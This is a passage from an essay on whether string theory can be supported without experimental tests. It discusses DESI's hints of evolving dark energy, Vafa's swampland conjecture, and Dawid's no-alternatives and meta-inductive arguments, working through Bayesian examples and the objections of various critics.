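| The same, plus Union supernovae | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| The same, plus Dark Energy Survey supernovae | 3.9 | 4.2 | 3.2 to 3.3 |

A gap of 3.1 standard deviations would arise by chance about once in 500 tries if dark energy were constant. Particle physicists require 5 standard deviations before claiming a discovery. The largest figure shrank when astronomers corrected the calibration of the supernovae, although the three catalogues now agree better.

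The recalibrated Dark Energy Survey data give w0 = -0.80 and wa = -0.72. Putting these values into the formula gives a dark energy density that peaked about four billion years ago and has since fallen by almost a tenth.

Anchordoqui and Lüst work on string-inspired models and clearly hope that the signal is real, but they report the objections. Some Bayesian comparisons favour constant dark energy, with the signal explained by mismatches between the data sets. Measurements of nearby objects also give an expansion rate today roughly 10% higher than the microwave background implies, and adding the nearby value to the fit cuts the disagreement with constant dark energy to between 1.4 and 2.4 standard deviations. However, if dark energy is constant, the combined data fit best with a negative total neutrino mass, which is impossible. Letting dark energy vary over time relieves that problem.

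Newer results have not settled whether dark energy is changing. Live Science's *'The dream has come true'* describes the Dark Energy Survey's full six-year analysis of January 2026, in which the standard model and a leading rival fit equally well. In September, *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (Lea, 2026) reported a new catalogue that again pointed to change. In November, the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans told Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, that she was "very convinced" by the evidence for unexpected expansion. A more extreme claim, made in November 2025, is that the expansion is already slowing down. *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (2026) reports a rebuttal led by Phil Wiseman, who attributes that claim to a misunderstanding.

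### How much this would support string theory

Vafa's group deserves credit for publishing their conjecture six years before DESI's first results. 404 Media quotes Vafa recalling that colleagues complained he was making string theory inconsistent with observation, because dark energy looked constant. If the signal holds up, the conjecture will have passed a test it could have failed.

It would support string theory as a whole much less strongly. Physicists proposed in the 1980s that dark energy might change, without using string theory, and a theorist who rejects string theory can easily accept DESI's result. The conjecture also gives no exact rate of change, because it gives the slope only as "of order one". Soon after the proposal, Vafa and others calculated that the data of the time allowed slopes only up to about 0.6, which they considered close enough to one.

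The details of DESI's best fit are also awkward, because they put w below -1 in the distant past, which an ordinary rolling field can never do. The "dark dimension", which Vafa and two colleagues proposed in 2022, may offer a way round this. It is a single hidden dimension, perhaps ten micrometres across, whose size fixes the amount of dark energy. Dark matter would then consist of gravitons moving in that dimension, and their mass would change with its size. *The Phenomenology of the Dark Dimension and Non-Supersymmetric Strings* (2026) argues that astronomers who assume a fixed mass would wrongly infer a w below -1.

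The dark dimension is the most testable idea to come out of the swampland programme. It lowers the energy at which gravity becomes strong to about 4 × 10^8 GeV, which is still about 30,000 times the LHC's collision energy. But experimenters could test it without a collider, because gravity should depart from the inverse-square law at distances only a few times shorter than those already tested. A null result would count against the dark dimension but barely affect string theory, because the proposal rests on extrapolated conjectures and not on an explicit solution of the theory.

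### The quarrel in 2026

In *The Trouble with Physics* (2006), the physicist Lee Smolin argued that the landscape had left string theory without predictions that could fail. Sabine Hossenfelder's *Lost in Math* (2018) accused theorists of trusting beauty where they lacked evidence. The argument flared up again in March 2026 with the journalist Natalie Wolchover's *Are Strings Still Our Best Hope for a Theory of Everything?*, which calls string theory the most popular candidate. But the most popular candidate may still lack broad support. Niayesh Afshordi, who helped run a large survey of physicists, told Gizmodo that string theory was among the ideas without overwhelming support, according to an excerpt in Brothers Judd Blog's *A Choice of Ideologies* (2026).

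Wolchover wrote her essay in response to a new paper in which Cliff Cheung and others derived a string scattering formula from a short list of assumptions. Hossenfelder had compared string theory to a zombie in 2024, but in a passage of the essay that Roughly Daily reprints, she says the paper "strengthens the argument for string theory". Her view shifted at least a little because of a consistency argument, without any new data.

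Woit answered Wolchover that string theorists had led the field down a "blind alley" and were now arguing that no other road exists. He objected that two of the assumptions match nothing in observed scattering or in successful theories, and that the researchers chose them because strings have those properties. In another post, *Various and Sundry* (2026), he writes that this part of physics died when its leaders called their ideas untestable rather than wrong. In an older Scientific American piece, *Why String Theory Is Still Not Even Wrong*, he complains of ugly, complicated models that explain little and of the lack of a consistent formulation. A finished theory that explained some feature of the standard model would answer these complaints without a new experiment. Smolin is stricter and wants a prediction that could turn out false.

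Among those sympathetic to string theory, Cheung accepts that his result cannot verify it, and Physics World's *String theory may be inevitable as a unified theory of physics* adds that the final answer must come from experiment. Dawid thinks the arguments for string theory look no weaker than they did 25 years ago. His case relies heavily on the failure to find a rival, so a convincing rival would damage it. He also observes that many string theorists have become more guarded in public and now defend their work as worth pursuing rather than probably true.

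Vafa's original conjecture exposes string theory to data more directly than any of these positions. If dark energy turned out to be constant after all, anyone who held the conjecture would have to give up either the conjecture or string theory, and they could keep string theory by adopting one of the weaker versions already proposed. DESI has finished its five-year survey of 47 million galaxies and quasars, and Τα Νέα's *Κοσμική ανατροπή* (2026) reports that the first papers on the full data should appear by 2027.

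## Can the failure to find a rival theory count as evidence?

Dawid's case for string theory relies heavily on the observation that after decades of work nobody has found another theory that does the same job. Dawid and two other philosophers, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger, have proved that under fairly mild assumptions this failure must make the known theory at least slightly more probable, even though it may only mean that the problem is hard or that physicists did not look properly. Critics have mostly disputed the size of the effect and the claim that there are no rivals.

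### Dawid's conditions

Physicists trust untested theories for all sorts of reasons, including elegance and the gut feeling of a famous colleague. Dawid thinks that neither gives other scientists a reason to share the trust, because nobody can measure elegance and no observation links it to success. He sets three conditions that better evidence should meet:

- It must be an observation about the world, of a kind that the theory itself could not predict.
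- Some further hypothesis must connect the observation with the theory. If this "meta-level" hypothesis is true, both the observation and the theory's viability must be more likely.
- The theory must make predictions, at least once physicists have fully worked it out.

A failed search does not easily meet the requirement that evidence be an observation about the world. Dawid wants evidence from outside "the system made up of scientists and their theories", and a failed search is a fact about scientists. He treats the failure as an observation about how research has gone, which could have gone otherwise. That is reasonable, but the evidence is then only as reliable as people's reports of how hard they searched.

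All of Dawid's arguments rely on the same connecting hypothesis, that very few possible theories fit the existing data. To show why an argument needs such a hypothesis, he considers the philosopher Dean Rickles's suggestion that string theory gains support from the new mathematics it has inspired. Dawid cannot find a hypothesis that would connect fertile mathematics to viability. A theory of a world more complicated than ours might inspire even more mathematics, but it would be false.

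String theory meets the remaining condition only on the assumption that physicists will eventually derive predictions from it, and nobody can check that assumption while the theory is unfinished.

Dawid does not claim that such evidence could ever replace a test. He compares it to testimony, which can be very reliable, although direct observation is the best way to check it. If arguments of this kind had succeeded every time for generations, he says, it would be irrational not to rely on them. But they have never settled a question conclusively in any science, and he expects only data to do so in physics.

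### The theorem

The proof appears in Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), *The No Alternatives Argument*, and it uses four quantities:

- T is the claim that the known theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations.
- F is the observation that scientists have not found a rival, despite looking hard for a long time.
- Y is the number of rivals that exist, whether or not anyone has thought of them. A rival has to meet the same theoretical requirements, fit the same data, and predict something different for a stated set of future experiments.
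- D is the difficulty of the problem, which also covers how clever the scientists are and what mathematics and computers they have.

The theory does not predict whether people will find rivals to it, so F has no direct connection to T. The link runs through Y, and it depends on five assumptions:

1. For someone who already knew how many rivals exist, learning that nobody had found one would not change the probability of T.
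2. The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of rivals.
3. At a given difficulty, more rivals never make a failed search more likely. With a given number of rivals, a harder problem never makes it less likely.
4. More rivals never make it more likely that the known theory is adequate.
5. At least two different numbers of rivals are possible for which the smaller number makes both the failed search and the theory's adequacy strictly more likely.

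From these it follows that P(T given F) > P(T). Evidence confirms a claim exactly when P(T and F) − P(T) × P(F) is positive. Dawid and colleagues rewrite this difference as a sum over pairs of possible numbers of rivals, i and k, in which every term contains the product

(t_i − t_k) × (f_i − f_k)

If there are i rivals, t_i is the probability that the theory is adequate and f_i is the probability that the search fails. Neither probability can increase with the number of rivals, so the two brackets never have opposite signs and no product is negative. The last assumption ensures that at least one product is positive.

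A second version of the theorem reaches the same result even if one allows for a sceptic's possible objection that infinitely many rivals always exist, as long as one is not completely certain that they do.

### A worked example

The theorem does not say how large the rise is. Suppose a physicist thinks there is a 10% chance that the known theory has no rivals and a 90% chance that it has nine. If there are k rivals, she gives the known theory a 1/(k+1) chance of being the right one. Before she considers the search, its probability is

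P(T) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

She thinks the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. With no rivals, nobody can find one. With nine, the chance that scientists find none is 0.1 if the problem is easy and 0.8 if it is hard, which averages 0.45. So

P(F) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.505

P(T and F) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.1405

P(T given F) = 0.1405 / 0.505 ≈ 0.28

The failed search raises the theory's probability from 0.19 to about 0.28. It has a larger effect on the probability that the problem is hard:

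P(hard given F) = 0.5 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8) / 0.505 ≈ 0.81

That is up from 0.5. Dawid and colleagues point out this possibility themselves and accept that it weakens the argument. The table shows how the result depends on what the physicist believed beforehand.

| Her beliefs before the search | P(T) before | P(T) after |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| She knows that the problem is easy | 0.19 | 0.57 |
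| She knows that the problem is hard | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| She gives "no rivals" a 1% chance | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| She gives "no rivals" a 50% chance | 0.55 | 0.72 |

A failed search is strong evidence only when scientists would probably have found a rival if there had been one. To show that they would have, Dawid relies on the meta-inductive argument, which is based on the past success of similar theories.

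### Disputes over the assumptions

Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the argument has a significant effect only if someone tunes the probabilities of different numbers of rivals in an implausible way, which he calls gerrymandering. The bottom rows of the table show why these probabilities matter, since the search barely changes the confidence of someone who thought from the start that rivals almost certainly exist. In his reply, *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, Dawid (2021) says that the probabilities the argument needs are plausible in a successful research field. This is a fair defence for particle physics, where theories have passed many tests, but it is much less convincing for quantum gravity, where no theory has passed any.

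*A note on “The no alternatives argument”* (2014) proves a more general theorem without assuming that difficulty is independent of the number of rivals.

The assumption that the search has no bearing on T once the number of rivals is known seems harder to defend. Scientists working on a problem that is too hard for them are less likely to find rivals, and presumably also less likely to have found the right theory. In the example, suppose that if there are nine rivals, the known theory has a 15% chance of being right when the problem is easy and 5% when it is hard. The average is still 10%, but the failed search now raises the theory's probability only to about 25%.

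van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s no alternatives argument*, complains that the proof begs the question, because it cannot convince an empiricist who does not already accept non-empirical confirmation. There is something in this, because anyone who accepts all five assumptions has more or less accepted that a failed search matters. But the assumptions are ordinary beliefs about searching. A detective who has checked every other suspect in a small village reasons in the same way, and most empiricists would let him.

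### Explaining more than expected

Dawid's unexpected-explanation argument concerns theories that physicists developed to solve one problem and later found to solve others. Suppose a field has 12 open problems, all solvable. If only three theories are possible, each must solve at least four problems on average. If thousands are possible, most may solve only the problem they were built for. A theory that solves several problems therefore suggests that few theories are possible. A failed search for rival theories supports the same hypothesis.

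For example, physicists introduced gauge symmetry, on which the electroweak theory depends, to remove infinities from their calculations. It then gave them a framework for classifying the elementary particles. String theorists point to the graviton, which appeared in a theory of the strong force, and to a calculation of the entropy of certain black holes.

Dawid admits that this argument is also weak on its own. The problems may be connected at some deeper level, so that any reasonable theory that solved one would solve the others. Daniele Oriti, a physicist who works on quantum gravity outside string theory, says in *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) that the only way to find out is to develop other theories that share the deeper principle and see whether they do equally well. He also insists that the argument counts only once the theory has solved the problem it was built for. This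 weakens the graviton example, because physicists had abandoned strings as a theory of the strong force by the time anyone proposed them as a theory of gravity. String theorists can reply that their theory now starts from gravity, but then the graviton is no longer unexpected.

### Ellis and Silk's appeal

In December 2014 the cosmologist George Ellis and the astrophysicist Joe Silk published an appeal in *Nature* to "defend the integrity of physics". They opposed relaxing the demand for testability to accommodate string theory or the multiverse, the idea that many universes exist. They were also among those who objected to the phrase "non-empirical confirmation". Hartmann (2016), in *Assessing Scientific Theories*, answered that ordinary Bayesian confirmation theory can handle the no-alternatives argument, so science doesn't need a new methodology. A year after the appeal, physicists and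 philosophers met in Munich for three days to discuss "Why trust a theory?"

Dawid later replied to Ellis in a letter to the journal Inference, *Non-Empirical But Scientific* (2017). He argued that physicists rely on the absence of alternatives even when they have data. In the late 1990s, two teams measured the brightness of distant supernovae and concluded that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Nobody doubted the measurements, but physicists spent several years ruling out other explanations before they accepted this conclusion. To accept it, they had to infer that no better explanation existed from the fact that nobody could think of one. Dawid says that if this inference is good enough there, nobody can dismiss it in principle where data are missing.

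This is probably his best argument, and it answers anyone who thinks that such reasoning is unscientific, but it leaves open how strongly the reasoning can support a theory by itself. The supernova data had already ruled out a universe whose expansion was slowing as expected, and later data of other kinds ruled out more explanations. The absence of alternatives was needed only to argue against the explanations that remained. In string theory, nearly all the support has to come from the absence of alternatives.

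If physicists trust string theory because it has no rivals, and a test eventually refutes it, their trust in the method should fall too. For Dawid, this makes the method itself testable and therefore scientifically legitimate. But no test can show whether it works for claims that nobody can ever test, and Dawid conceded that it might not apply to the multiverse at all. In his reply, which Inference printed below the letter, Ellis agreed with this point and also accepted that support for a theory can build up before any observation. He gave gravitational radiation as an example, though an imperfect one, because most of the confidence before 2015 came from observations of the binary pulsar.

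*Who Needs Non-Empirical Confirmation?*, a physicist's post on the blog 4gravitons, rejects Dawid's examples more than his idea. It argues that such confirmation matters only if scientists build new work on an assumption that nobody has established. Most string theorists, it says, do not assume that the theory is true of our world, because they use it as a mathematical tool for studying other theories. That may well be correct about daily practice, but it does not help an outsider who wants to know how likely string theory is to be true.

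### Appraisal and validation

Rovelli presented his criticism at the Munich meeting. He agrees with Dawid that scientists have always trusted some theories before the evidence arrived. Kepler trusted Copernicus's system before its predictions were better than Ptolemy's, and Einstein trusted general relativity before the eclipse of 1919. But he calls this early trust a preliminary appraisal and wants to keep it strictly separate from validation, the process that makes a theory reliable enough for everyone to use. We entrust our lives to Newton's mechanics whenever we cross a bridge, but he says that nobody sensible would do the same with a prediction of string theory.

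He thinks that Bayesian language hides this difference. In the Bayesian sense, seeing one Chinese person in Piccadilly Circus confirms the theory that most Londoners are Chinese. Some string theorists, he says, were happy to hear that their theory had plenty of confirmation and did not dwell on which kind. He also insists on data for a psychological reason: people pile up arguments for what they already believe. His best example is medicine, which became successful largely because doctors stopped trusting plausible arguments for their remedies and began checking statistically whether patients recovered.

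Dawid agrees that only data can validate a theory, so this part of the dispute is largely about wording. The two sides still disagree about how probable a theory can become without data. Rovelli reports that the string theorist Joe Polchinski put the probability that string theory is correct at 98.5%. In the worked example, a failed search can bring a physicist to that figure only if he or she was already about 96% sure that there were no rivals. Polchinski had other arguments, but the failed search cannot have contributed much unless he was already nearly convinced.

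Rovelli's own figures are open to a similar objection. He gives the Higgs boson a "Bayesian degree of confidence" of 99.9999% because its discovery reached five standard deviations. Like the 0.5% for the LZ event, that figure describes only how rarely background alone would imitate the signal. To be confident that the signal came from the Higgs boson, physicists also had to judge that no other particle would explain the data better, which is the kind of judgement Dawid describes.

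### Whether there are really no rivals

Rovelli works on loop quantum gravity, which applies quantum mechanics directly to space itself and does not try to unify gravity with the other forces. Its supporters, like string theorists, call their theory the only game in town. Both groups can be right, because they start from different requirements. According to Dawid, string theory starts from gauge field theory, the framework of modern particle physics, whereas the other approaches start more modestly from the basic principles of quantum mechanics. Rovelli concludes that any theory has no alternatives under suitable assumptions, and that those assumptions may be wrong.

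The theorem can allow for this, because it defines rivals relative to a set of requirements. In the worked example, a theory with no rivals is certain to be right, but this holds only if the right theory meets the requirements. A physicist who gives that only an even chance must halve both figures, so the failed search raises her confidence in the theory from about 0.10 to 0.14. The claim that string theory has no alternatives can therefore be no more convincing than the claim that gauge field theory is the correct starting point at the Planck scale.

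How people count theories also matters. Dawid and colleagues treat two theories as one if they make the same predictions or differ only in a detail such as the value of a constant. They say that before 2012 physicists had a good no-alternatives argument for the Higgs mechanism in general, whether it involved one Higgs field or several, and elementary or composite particles. But some theorists had proposed models with no Higgs boson, which were real rivals until the LHC found the particle.

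Oriti goes further and says that the premise of the argument is never true. In his view, a theory seems to have no alternatives because its supporters have either adopted requirements that exclude the others or judged the others too undeveloped to count. The second judgement is often unfair, because a large programme with decades of funding will look more complete than a small new one. Either way, people have already assessed the theories by other standards, and the no-alternatives argument adds nothing to that assessment. He worries that the argument strengthens the consensus it came from and discourages people from looking for rivals.

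He also objects that the argument would favor whichever explanation of a new phenomenon came first, and would make that explanation less probable as soon as someone proposed another. The first consequence does not follow from the theorem. If nobody has searched yet, the failure to find a rival is nearly certain however many rivals exist, so it does not support the theory. The second does follow, since in the worked example discovering a rival would lower the theory's probability from 0.19 to 0.10. That seems right, because a physicist who learns that another theory explains the same facts should be less sure of her own.

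Oriti recommends that physicists develop as many alternatives as possible and search even harder when one theory seems to have no rivals. He presents this as a replacement for the no-alternatives argument, but it would also strengthen that argument. If a determined effort cut the chance of missing nine rivals on a hard problem from 0.8 to 0.3, a failed search would raise the theory's probability to about 0.42 instead of 0.28. By this measure, string theory's dominance weakens the no-alternatives argument for it, because fewer people are working seriously on alternatives.

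### Rivals nobody has thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford uses the history of science against arguments of this kind. As Oriti quotes him, scientists in nearly every field have repeatedly been able to think of only one or a few theories that fitted their evidence, and later research has routinely turned up very different theories that fitted it equally well. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, had no serious rival for about two centuries before Einstein's. Stanford concludes that our best theories probably have such alternatives now.

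Dawid can reply that this objection would also leave no reason to trust even the next prediction of a well-tested theory. Unless the number of possible theories is strongly limited, some unknown alternative would fit the past data equally well and predict something else. It also helps his case that he asks only for viability within a given regime, since Einstein's theory did not make Newton's any less viable for cannonballs.

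This reply works best when the regime extends only slightly beyond what physicists have already explored. The search for the Higgs boson was such a case, because physicists hoped to find it at the next collider, the LHC. String theory's characteristic predictions concern the Planck scale, and a regime that extends that far leaves a great deal of room for theories that nobody has thought of.

### Cosmic inflation

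Inflation is a useful case because some data already support it. In *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment*, Wolf (2023) applies all three of Dawid's arguments to inflation and finds that only the unexpected-explanation argument is strong.

In the early 1980s Alan Guth was studying how the early universe would behave if the electroweak and strong forces had once been a single force. He found that it would have expanded extremely fast for a moment, and realised that this expansion, called inflation, could solve two old puzzles. The microwave background has the same temperature in every direction to about one part in 100,000, although in the standard big bang model light never had time to travel between most of the regions we see in different directions. With inflation, those regions were once close together. Space is also very nearly flat, which without inflation requires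 the early universe to have had almost exactly one particular density. Inflation would have flattened space whatever the density was.

Theorists then found that inflation would have stretched tiny quantum fluctuations into the slight differences in density from which galaxies grew. The theory implied that these differences should be nearly equal in strength at all sizes, and later measurements agreed. Wolf counts this as both an unexpected explanation and a successful prediction. By Dawid's definition, data that a theory predicts are ordinary empirical evidence, so the best non-empirical argument for inflation is partly empirical.

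Inflation's leading rivals are bouncing models, in which the universe contracted slowly before it began to expand, and the contraction smoothed and flattened it. Most of these models need both an additional field, to produce the right differences in density, and changes to the theory of gravity, to keep the bounce stable. But they avoid an objection to inflation from Roger Penrose and others, that a universe starting from a singularity would almost certainly have had too much entropy for inflation to begin. Wolf thinks it is too early to say that inflation has no alternatives, and he reports that Dawid and Casey McCoy largely agree. There are also at least 74 versions of the simplest kind of inflation, so a claim to have no rivals could apply only to the general idea.

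Wolf and Dawid disagree about the meta-inductive argument. Wolf finds it weak because, unlike the theory of the weak force without a Higgs boson, the big bang model without inflation is consistent and agrees with the data. He therefore thinks inflation's explanatory merits are excellent reasons to pursue the theory but much weaker reasons to believe it.

Inflation should also have produced gravitational waves, which would have left a distinctive pattern in the polarisation of the microwave background. Searches have not found this pattern, and their limits already count against many of the simplest versions of inflation. A detection alone would not single out inflation, because some bouncing models and cosmic strings can also produce such waves. But Wolf expects that the detailed properties of the waves could exclude those sources, which would leave inflation with far fewer rivals.

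## Do past successes in physics support theories that are still untested?

How much a physicist can learn from a failed search for rival theories depends on how many rivals she expected to exist. In the worked example, the search raised a theory's probability only from 0.19 to 0.28, because she initially thought nine rivals were much more likely than none. Dawid's meta-inductive argument uses the track record of physics to decide how many rivals she should expect before the search.

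### From past theories to the number of rivals

As Dawid states it, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Theories in a research field that met certain conditions have tended to turn out viable.
2. A new theory in the field meets the same conditions.
3. So the new theory is more likely to be viable than it would be without that record.

Dawid claims only that the record of past successes raises an untested theory's probability. He says none of his three arguments can establish on its own that the rise is large, and that a large rise becomes plausible only when at least two of them support the same theory.

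Huggett says that Dawid has two conditions in mind for particle physics. Physicists must have searched for an alternative to the theory without finding one, and the theory must give a unified explanation of a range of physical systems. The electroweak theory met both conditions, and experiments at CERN in the 1970s and 1980s confirmed it. Oriti thinks the argument amounts to sensible advice to check whether a given standard has been a good guide in the history of science, especially in the nearest field. Following that advice requires counting the failures as well as the successes.

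Dawid and colleagues use a field's record of success to estimate how many rival theories could solve its problems. If a hundred theories fitted the old data, scientists would have to be very lucky to pick the one that survives the next experiment. So if a field's theories keep surviving, its problems probably have few solutions. A physicist can then use the estimated number of solutions to the old problems as her starting point for a new one. Statisticians call this the empirical Bayes method, and an insurer does much the same when it sets a new driver's premium from the accident records of similar drivers.

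The effect can be large. Suppose all the problems in a field are alike, so that there is a 10% chance that no theory has rivals and a 90% chance that every theory has nine. As before, a theory with no rivals always succeeds, and a theory with nine succeeds one time in ten.

| Earlier successes in the field | Probability of "no rivals" | Probability of the new theory after a failed search |
|---|---|---|
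| None | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| One | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Two | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Two earlier successes make a weak argument strong. A single earlier failure would instead prove that each of these problems has nine rival theories, and the new theory's probability would drop to 0.10. Both results assume that the problems are alike. Dawid and colleagues admit that their account of the meta-inductive argument is informal and only partly justifies relying on a failed search for alternatives. They add that the argument cannot help philosophers, whose theories have no record of tests.

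### The reference class problem

How closely a new problem resembles past ones depends on which past ones the physicist picks. An actuary estimating the probability that a 60-year-old man will reach 80 gets different figures from data on men in general, smokers and marathon runners, and the man may belong to all three groups. This is the reference class problem. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that all the main interpretations of probability have their own versions of it, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief. Many philosophers think it affects only people who define probability as a frequency. If Hájek is right, a Bayesian physicist cannot avoid it by saying that the probability is only her degree of belief.

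Laplace's rule of succession makes the problem easy to see. It starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely. After s successes in n trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The tallies below are invented for illustration and do not count real theories.

| How the physicist classifies the new theory | Successes | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
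| With theories that all succeeded | 6 of 6 | 7/8 |
| With a mixed group | 6 of 12 | 1/2 |
| With theories that all failed | 0 of 6 | 1/8 |

The same theory can belong to all three groups. If the physicist has no idea which group is right and averages the three results, she gets 1/2, which is also what the rule gives for a field with no record.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical methods can reduce the reference class problem when someone makes a great many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. These methods can help an insurer with millions of drivers, but string theory is an individual case, and there are at most a few dozen theories to compare it with.

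### The record of particle physics

For particle physics, the main candidates for the list are these:

| Prediction | Why theorists expected it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral currents, weak interactions carried by the Z | The electroweak theory required them | Found in 1973 |
| Charm quark | It explained a tiny mass difference between kaons | Found in 1974 |
| W and Z bosons | They carry the weak force | Found in 1983 |
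| Top quark | The bottom quark needed a partner | Found in 1995 |
| Higgs boson | It completed the account of the W and Z masses | Found in 2012 |
| Technicolor, a new strong force in place of the Higgs field | It avoided the fine tuning of the Higgs mass | Simplest versions conflict with measurements at LEP |
| Grand unification, which merges the strong and electroweak forces | It explained why the electron's and proton's charges match exactly | Simplest version failed |
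| Weak-scale supersymmetry, with partners near 1 TeV | Naturalness | Not found at the LHC |

If the W and Z count separately, there are six successes, and Laplace's rule gives 7/8. Adding the three failures lowers this to 7/11, or about 64%. But all six successes belong to the standard model, so one could equally count them as a single successful theory whose consequences were confirmed one by one. That count gives 2/3 without the failures and 1/3 with them. The probability therefore ranges from 33% to 88% depending on how the cases are counted, even with no disagreement about what the experiments found.

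The list also leaves out theories that most people have forgotten. In 1972 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow published a theory of the weak force that used the same methods as the electroweak theory, including gauge symmetry and a Higgs field, but had no neutral currents. Experimenters refuted it within two years. Textbooks describe the theory that won, so a tally taken from textbooks makes the method look better than it was.

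Nowry (2024), in *The Shortcomings of Extra-Empirical Justifications for String Theory*, suggests that Dawid may have committed the base rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how common something is. Suppose theorists propose 100 theories, of which 10 are viable, and 9 of the viable theories and 30 of the others meet Dawid's conditions. Nearly every viable theory then meets the conditions, but a theory that meets them has only a 9 in 39 chance of being viable, or 23%. Dawid's argument as he states it does not commit the fallacy, because its first premise is about the success rate among theories that met the conditions, but supporting that premise by listing famous successes would commit it.

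Dawid could fairly exclude some of the failures. Technicolor never met the condition that no alternative was known, because the ordinary Higgs field was always a well-known rival. Grand unification is a harder case, because it explained several things at once and experiments have refuted only particular versions. If we treat the general idea as the theory, it is still untested and should count as neither a success nor a failure.

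### What the successful predictions had in common

Wolf treats the Higgs mechanism as the best case for the argument and sets out Dawid's reasoning in four steps. Physicists needed quantum field theory to describe fast particles at very small distances. To get sensible answers, they needed theories whose infinities they could remove, and those theories have gauge symmetry. Gauge symmetry is compatible with massive particles only if there is something like the Higgs mechanism. Experiments had strongly supported every step except the last.

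The Higgs sector was a separable part of the standard model, but the model could not give the W and Z bosons their masses without it. Every earlier success that involved those masses had therefore already tested the Higgs mechanism to some extent. The standard model's successes do not test string theory in this way, because its predictions are just as accurate without strings at every energy reached so far.

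Woit (2014) makes a related objection in *String Theory and Post-Empiricism*. He finds the Higgs example "very hard to take seriously", because by 2012 the standard model had passed exhaustive tests that provided a great deal of indirect evidence for the particle. He is right about the evidence, since by 2011 precise measurements of the W and Z implied that the Higgs boson weighed less than about 160 GeV if the standard model was correct. A theory with no experimental support does not obviously belong in the same class as one with that kind of support.

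String theory grew out of the same research tradition as the standard model, and it keeps the principles of quantum mechanics and the requirement that probabilities add up to one. Wolf reports Joe Polchinski's view that replacing points with strings is the only way to extend those methods to gravity. But Huggett asks whether present-day string theory still belongs to the tradition that produced the earlier successes, since much of it now uses quite different methods. String theory also extrapolates much further. Each of the particles that physicists found was within roughly a factor of ten of energies they had already explored, whereas strings probably lie at least thirteen powers of ten beyond the LHC. Dawid's own 2013 book, as Wolf quotes it, limits the inference to "future predictions of a similar kind".

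In a post on Sabine Hossenfelder's blog, Dawid answered critics of the book by arguing that a strong record of confirmation in a field can, under certain conditions, make its untested theories more probable. Woit replied that this asks people to believe particle theorists because they used to be successful, even though the argument is needed because data have become hard to get. Woit's objection seems the most serious one. In the 1970s a theorist who guessed wrong usually learned so within a few years, as Georgi and Glashow did, and dropped the idea or repaired it. Theorists built their good record under this constant correction, and it may not carry over to those who have worked without it since 1984.

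### Whether the record counts twice

The philosopher Cristin Chall argues that the meta-inductive argument adds no support because physicists have already counted its evidence. Any successor to the standard model has to reproduce the standard model's successes, so those successes already bear on string theory as ordinary evidence, if they bear on it at all, and should not be counted again.

Dawid replies, in Wolf's summary, that the meta-level evidence is distinct from the measurements that physical theories predict. The standard model predicts how often a Z boson decays into electrons, but neither it nor any successor predicts how often physicists guess right. Two histories of physics could end with identical data but differ in how often theorists succeeded. In the first, their first well-supported proposal survives every time, and in the second they go through five proposals for each success.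 A string theorist in the first history has more reason for optimism, although string theory has to fit the same measurements in both.

That answers the double-counting objection, but it does not make the extra evidence strong, because a record of good guesses about one kind of problem may be only weak evidence about another kind.

### Two awkward cases: the aether and general relativity

In the nineteenth century nearly all physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium that fills space and carries light as air carries sound. Nowry argues that Dawid's arguments would have made an equally compelling case for the version defended by the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, and that this version has since been refuted. The comparison is useful, but Poincaré's version is an odd choice because he and the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz arranged their theory so that no experiment could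 detect motion through the aether. For light and electricity, it makes the same predictions as Einstein's special relativity. Physicists dropped the aether because they did not need it. By Dawid's definition, Poincaré's theory is still viable for light and electricity, and since Dawid and colleagues treat theories with the same predictions as one theory, it may even count as a success.

Earlier aether theories make Nowry's point better. Sound, water waves and earthquakes all travel through a medium, so theories that assigned a medium to a wave had always been right. Hardly anyone could imagine a wave without one. The wave theory of light had also explained and predicted far more than its inventors intended, including a bright spot at the centre of a round object's shadow. If the Earth moves through a medium that carries light, light should travel at slightly different speeds in different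 directions. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for this difference in 1887 and found less than a twentieth of what they expected.

All three of Dawid's arguments would have supported the prediction that failed. Physicists had extended a pattern that held for every other known wave to the one wave that turned out to be different. String theorists extend methods that work for the other three known forces to gravity, which may also turn out to be different. One such failure does not refute the meta-inductive argument, which claims only a tendency, but it should be counted when assessing that tendency.

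General relativity poses another problem for Dawid's argument. van Dongen (2021), in *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics*, assumes that Dawid's class of successful theories should include it, and objects that Einstein did not work in the way the argument requires. Einstein checked his ideas against Mercury's orbit while developing the theory, and there were rival theories of gravity. Astronomers could not explain a shift in the orbit of 43 arcseconds a century. In 1913 Einstein and Michele Besso calculated that an early version of the theory gave 18 of them, and the final version of November 1915 gave all 43. The theory therefore already agreed with a striking piece of data when he published it, so its success is not an example of a theory being trusted without data and later confirmed.

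Dawid could leave general relativity out of his class, but the class would then consist almost entirely of the standard model. Including it helps his opponents, since Rovelli and Lee Smolin, according to van Dongen, think the same arguments work just as well for loop quantum gravity. Supporters of loop quantum gravity can point to general relativity's impressive record. As Wolf recounts, cosmologists took a theory tested in the solar system and applied it at distances more than fifteen powers of ten larger. Arthur Eddington showed in 1930 that Einstein's equations did not allow a stable universe of constant size, and the universe is indeed expanding. The same equations predicted gravitational waves. But these were consequences of an existing theory, and a quantum theory of gravity would be a new one, so general relativity's record supports loop quantum gravity no better than the standard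 model's record supports string theory.

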